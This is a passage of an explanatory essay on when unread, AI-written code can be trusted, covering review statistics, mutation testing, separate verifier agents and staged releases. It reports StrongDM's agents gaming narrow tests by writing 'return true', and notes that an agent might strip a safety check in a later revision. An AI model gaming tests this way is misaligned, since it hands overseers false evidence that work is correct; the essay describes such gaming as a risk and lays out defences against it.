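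In one test, people needed a pattern for strings of a's and b's with a b in every even position. A popular wrong answer was `((a|b)b)+`, which means one or more pairs, each ending in b. The string "aba" should match, since its only even position holds a b, but the pattern rejects it because its length is odd. It is much easier to see that "aba" should match than to notice the mistake by reading the pattern.

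Groups of 50 people tried the task. Of those who chose among the four patterns without PICK, 22 percent got it right, compared with 60 to 72 percent of those who used it. In another task, where none of the candidates was correct, the figures were 26 percent without PICK and 66 to 70 percent with it. People answering PICK's questions give a second, separate account of what they want, which restores some of the lost redundancy.

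Many of them still ended up with the wrong answer. PICK's questions cover only differences between its candidates, so they can't reveal a mistake that all four share. The method also needs a language in which a computer can work out where two specifications differ. That is possible for text patterns and some access rules, but not in general for SQL queries. How to apply the method to the specification of a whole system is an open question, because someone would first have to decide which cases to show and in how much detail.

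## When is it reasonable to trust code that nobody has read?

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, and many now ship without anyone having read them. Trusting such a program can be reasonable if there is other evidence that it works, some of that evidence is independent of the agent that wrote it, and the evidence is strong enough given the harm a mistake could do. A trial run and a backup are enough for a script that renames photos, but a system that moves money needs much more, including a person to read its most dangerous parts.

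### How much code goes unread

AI companies report how much of their code AI writes, but rarely how much of it people read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), OpenAI and Google also report shares of 75 percent or more. Remarks by staff suggest that people do not read all of this code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

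Better measurements come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025. Engineers were to double the number of code changes they merged, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
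| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written. Nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer, and many of the others got an approval without a word of comment. (The doubling is a raw figure. He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI itself is about 1.5 times.)

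The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organizations and found that people still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line, and on AI-assisted changes the number of comments per line fell to 36 percent of its early 2024 level. A drop of roughly that size would result if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, and the typical regular contributor's output did grow by about that much.

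Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual figure for human-written changes. However, the only reviewer was often the person who had started the agent. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

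### What reverts don't measure

At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The number of code changes that developers reverse can grow even when the share they reverse is stable. He et al. estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share fell even though developers were undoing more work. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, but we can't tell from the data whether they repaired old code or new AI-written code.

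A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Java's binary search ran for about nine years before its overflow bug broke anyone's program, and revert counts would not have revealed the bug during that time. Revert counts also reveal little about unexploited security holes or code that works but is hard to change. The measures used by He and colleagues miss defects, incidents and maintainability, as they acknowledge.

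### Should people read everything, nothing or only the risky parts?

The best argument for reading all code is that tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A reader can notice something nobody was looking for, such as the random-number generator in the Berkeley data store that kept no values. Reading also ensures that at least one person on the team knows how the code works.

The main argument against reading all the code is the time it takes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used agents to build a product of about a million lines in five months. Reading it once would take 12,500 hours at 80 lines an hour, the pace of the professionals in the NASA experiment. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and even seven people have only about 6,000 working hours in five months.

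Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming textbook *Clean Code*, took the opposite position on 23 July 2026. He posted that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because otherwise he couldn't benefit from their speed. He relied instead on checks, including several kinds of test, quality metrics and mutation testing, which adds faults to the code to see if the tests detect them. He said these checks gave him very high confidence in the code. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who began programming in 1981, supports Martin's position and describes an argument between "craftsmen" who insist on reading every line and "shippers" who call reading a bad habit.

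A simple calculation shows why Martin's position isn't absurd. Suppose 20 percent of changes contain a bug and a reader spots the bug half of the time. Of 100 changes, the reader approves 80 good ones and 10 faulty ones, so an approved change has an 11 percent chance of being faulty. If the team instead uses tests that catch 95 percent of faulty changes, 80 good changes and 1 faulty one pass, and the chance falls to about 1 percent. But it is hard to know that the tests are that good, especially when the agent wrote them.

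Martin also compared AI-written code to the output of a compiler, which programmers rarely inspect. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him as trusting "within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI". Two differences weaken the comparison. Source code fixes most of what the compiled program must do, while a request to an agent leaves many decisions open. Millions of people also use the same compiler, so one person's bug report can help everyone, but a program written by an agent may have only a few users.

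By 19 August Martin was saying that he "barely" looked at the code. He also described controlling the agents as hard work that took all his engineering skill, according to Goldsmith (2026) in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*. In October Seemann (2026) mentioned in passing in *Releasing AI-generated software* that Martin had since "walked back on his harness use". The harness is the set of checks around the agents.

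Seemann, a software developer who at first questioned how anyone could know that unread code is correct, realized that reading had never given him that knowledge either, because careful reviewers miss bugs too. He describes software engineering as making falsifiable predictions about a program and checking them quickly, and he says agents can do this as well as people can. He concludes that a process without human readers only has to be better than the one it replaces. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved it yet.

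A middle position is to read only some of the code. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) argues that there is now too much code for people to read it all, so they should choose deliberately where automatic checks are enough. One way is to read the code where a mistake could do the most harm. If 400 lines of a 30,000-line program move money, a person can read those lines in five hours, while the whole program would take more than nine weeks of full-time work. A surprising result, such as the Berkeley store's sudden gain in speed, is also a good reason to read the code.

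Reading only selected changes fails if a dangerous one looks routine. A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which files a human must always read, rather than leaving that choice to the agent, and by reading a random sample of the rest. But a change to a file that seems harmless can still affect the code that moves money.

### Two teams that don't require reading

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, started a three-person AI team in July 2025. Two of the team's rules, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, are that people must not write code and must not review it.

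The team soon found agents taking shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team then wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often hid them from the agents. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

StrongDM's product depends on outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, a messaging system. Agents built working imitations of six of these services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. But if an imitation differs from the real service, a program can pass every scenario and still fail in use. A team member said they reduce this risk by requiring each imitation to work with the real service's popular client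 libraries.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, satisfaction is 99 percent whether the other ten show a slightly confusing message or give a former employee access to the company's files.

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports seeing working demonstrations when the team was three months old. The team has also released about 32,000 lines of code for storing AI conversations. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison thinks would make the approach much less attractive. The team has shown that it can build working software this way, but not how reliable the software is, because McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents.

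The OpenAI team had a looser rule. Its engineers could review changes but didn't have to, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. The product had hundreds of users inside the company, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

The team let few checks delay a change, because delays did more harm than mistakes, which were easy to fix. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where work moves slowly. Whether it is reasonable also depends on how much harm a mistake can do, which is little if an internal tool breaks for an hour. Lopopolo reports that the product sometimes breaks and gets fixed, but doesn't say how often.

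### Separating the builder from the tester

When one agent writes a program, writes its tests and declares it finished, all the evidence that the program works comes from that agent. Sion and April point out that even if the agent neither games the tests nor misreads the specification, it may test only the parts it thought of, so a later change can break the rest without any test failing.

They propose giving the work to a builder, a verifier and a person:

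1. Before any code exists, the person approves a "Verification Contract". This lists what someone must demonstrate before release, and with what kind of evidence.
2. The verifier writes tests from the specification without seeing the program.
3. The verifier then reads the program and adds tests for its weak points.
4. If a test fails, the builder learns which input failed and which promise it broke, but never sees the test itself. The verifier doesn't repair anything.
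5. The person receives a report on each requirement, including what nobody has verified, and decides whether to release the program.

The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the length of the program, so a person may be able to read the contract and the report even when there is too much code to read.

Sion and April tested part of this scheme on three small Python services. They planted 46 faults, all of which passed the visible tests. The builder's own tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults on average. A separate verifier using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 95.4 percent. In one case, the builder had correctly tied a payment's identifying key to the user instead of the login session but had never tested this, so its tests would have missed a later change that got it wrong.

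Using a different company's model as the verifier didn't improve the average, which was 85.1 percent. That comparison involved only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester. A fresh context also doesn't remove the blind spots that AI reviewers share.

The builder's original programs were all correct, so the study shows only how well the tests caught planted faults. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so most of the difference between them came from a few faults.

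Independent tests can be wrong too. Automatically stopping a release when a test failed would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mainly because the researchers' own testing software mistakenly ran some tests without the values they needed. The builder had noticed this mistake and refused to change its program. Fixing the mistake reduced the number to 8.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests can detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails. If it "survives" because every test passes, the tests may be missing a check.

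Suppose a shop takes $5 off orders of $50 or more, with prices in cents:

`if (total >= 5000) total = total - 500;`

One test checks that 6,000 becomes 5,500, and another checks that 4,000 stays the same. Together they run the line and take the branch both ways, so a coverage report would show no gaps. But if the tool changes `>=` to `>`, both tests still pass. A third test, with a total of exactly 5,000, kills this mutant.

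The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original program. If 2 of 40 mutants behave like the original and the tests kill 34, the score is 34/38, or 89 percent. Deciding which mutants to leave out can be hard, because no general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike.

Surviving mutants can also reveal code that does nothing. In the rebuilt `less`, a tool could have deleted the lines that stored the user's choice for any of the eleven dead options, and every test would still have passed.

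A perfect mutation score doesn't show that a program is correct. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of "$50 or more". An agent that misreads this as "more than $50" will write `>` and may add a test that an order of exactly $50 gets no discount. That test kills the mutant with `>=`, which is the version the shop wanted. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, so someone else has to check that behaviour against the specification.

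Small planted faults may also be easier to catch than subtle ones. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a mutation score of 95.2 percent but caught only 85.1 percent of the more carefully chosen faults.

### Other evidence, and ways to limit the damage

Held-out tests lose their value as an agent learns from their results, so the team needs to reserve some for a final check. These tests can combine features that the visible tests cover separately, as SpecBench's do.

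Before a new program replaces an old one, the team can run differential testing by sending the same real requests to both. Users get only the old program's answers while people investigate any differences, so the test poses little risk to users.

Realistic workloads matter even when there is nothing to compare with, as the rebuilt `make` showed.

Restricting a program's permissions limits the damage a mistake can do, though it doesn't make the program more likely to be correct. A program that prepares sales reports, for example, only needs to read orders. With a read-only database account, it may still print a wrong total, but it can't delete an order. The database has to enforce the limit, because a check inside the program could contain a bug, or the agent could remove it in its next revision.

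In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. Suppose a shop handles a million orders a day and sends 1 percent of them through the new version. A bug that spoils one order in 1,000 will affect about 10 orders on the first day instead of 1,000. Rarer bugs can easily go unnoticed at this stage. A bug that spoils one order in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of affecting any of the first 10,000 orders. A one-day trial will also miss a bug that appears only at the end of the month.

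Staged release depends on someone noticing failures and on the team being able to return to the old version (a rollback). A rollback may take minutes, but it doesn't recall emails or return money that the new version has already sent. The old version may also be unable to read records the new one has saved, so the team should test the rollback before release.

### A photo script and a payment system

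Suppose someone asks an agent for a script that renames 4,000 holiday photos by the date they were taken, and a company asks for a system to take customers' payments. The two need very different evidence:

| Evidence | Photo script | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Not needed | Yes, from a separate verifier |
| Mutation testing | Not needed | Yes, especially for code that charges or refunds |
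| Comparison with a reference program | Not needed | Replay past payments without moving money |
| Realistic workload | Run it on a copy of the photos | Add heavy traffic, lost connections and crashes |
| Limited permissions | One folder, no internet access | No power to erase records, and a cap on each charge |
| Staged release and rollback | Keep the originals | Start with a few customers, and have a way to refund them |
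| Reading | Optional | Yes, for the code that moves money or checks permission |

The worst thing the photo script might do is give two photos the same name and overwrite one. The owner can copy the folder, run the script on the copy and compare the files' contents before and after. If 4,000 photos go in and 3,988 come out, the script has lost 12. The owner should also look at a few dates, because a camera clock may have been wrong.

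The owner has tried the script on every photo it is supposed to rename, which is better evidence than most tests provide. The 3/n rule for clean runs isn't needed because there are no future inputs to predict. That changes if the owner uses the script again next year on photos from a new phone, or gives it to a friend who has no backup.

The payment system has to handle situations that nobody can collect in advance. One of the requirements in Sion and April's example is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. A customer presses "pay", the connection fails before an answer arrives, and the customer's app tries again. To prevent a double charge, the app sends the same key both times, and the server remembers which keys it has handled:

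```
pay(key, amount):
    if key in done: return done[key]
    result = charge(amount)
    done[key] = result
    return result
```

A simple test sends the same key twice and checks that the card is charged only once. This program passes, and the test also kills the mutant that lacks the first line of the function. But if both requests arrive at almost the same time, each can look for the key before the other has saved it, and the customer pays twice. The customer also pays twice if the server crashes after charging the card but before saving the key.

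A reader who understands threads could see both faults in these five lines. A tester can expose them by sending simultaneous requests and by stopping the server between the two steps, much as Jepsen does with databases. Ordinary traffic would expose them slowly. Three million payments without a double charge would support an upper bound of one per million, but the timing that triggers the two faults might rarely occur in those payments.

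One repair is to reserve the key in the database before charging, under a rule that lets only one request reserve it. The server also sends the key to the bank, which should refuse a second charge with the same key. After a crash, the server can check with the bank whether the charge went through. The company can prove that the reservation rule holds in its own code, but the bank's refusal of duplicates is an environment assumption.

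After release, the company should compare its records with the bank's every day. The agent didn't write the bank's records, so they can expose a mistake that the payment system and its tests share.

### What reading still provides

People read code partly to understand the system well enough to change or repair it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who realizes on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

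Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In their "comprehension audits", outside experts would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the research. Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No AI company has tried the scheme yet.

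Reading can also keep code easy to change. Agents on the OpenAI team copied patterns from the existing code, including poor ones. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up, but later wrote down their preferences as rules and had agents look for violations, which spared them most of this work. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether a system built entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

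Someone also has to be responsible for what the program does. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that an AI model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the developer approved the release. His earlier essay, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), gives the example of James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The blogger Vivian Voss describes a 2025 California law that stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A revised European directive, which applies from December 2026, makes software producers liable for defects even if nobody proves they were at fault.

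Reviewers are already more cautious about AI-written changes than human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they judge proposed changes. If doubts remained, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 29 percent gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause, compared with 15 percent for human-written ones.

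Reading code doesn't settle who is responsible for it, since people can deny responsibility for changes they have read or accept it for changes they haven't. A manager who approves an unread payment system can still show what the company required before release, who tested the system independently and which risks the company knowingly accepted. If the only record is the agent's own passing tests, the manager can show little beyond having trusted the agent.
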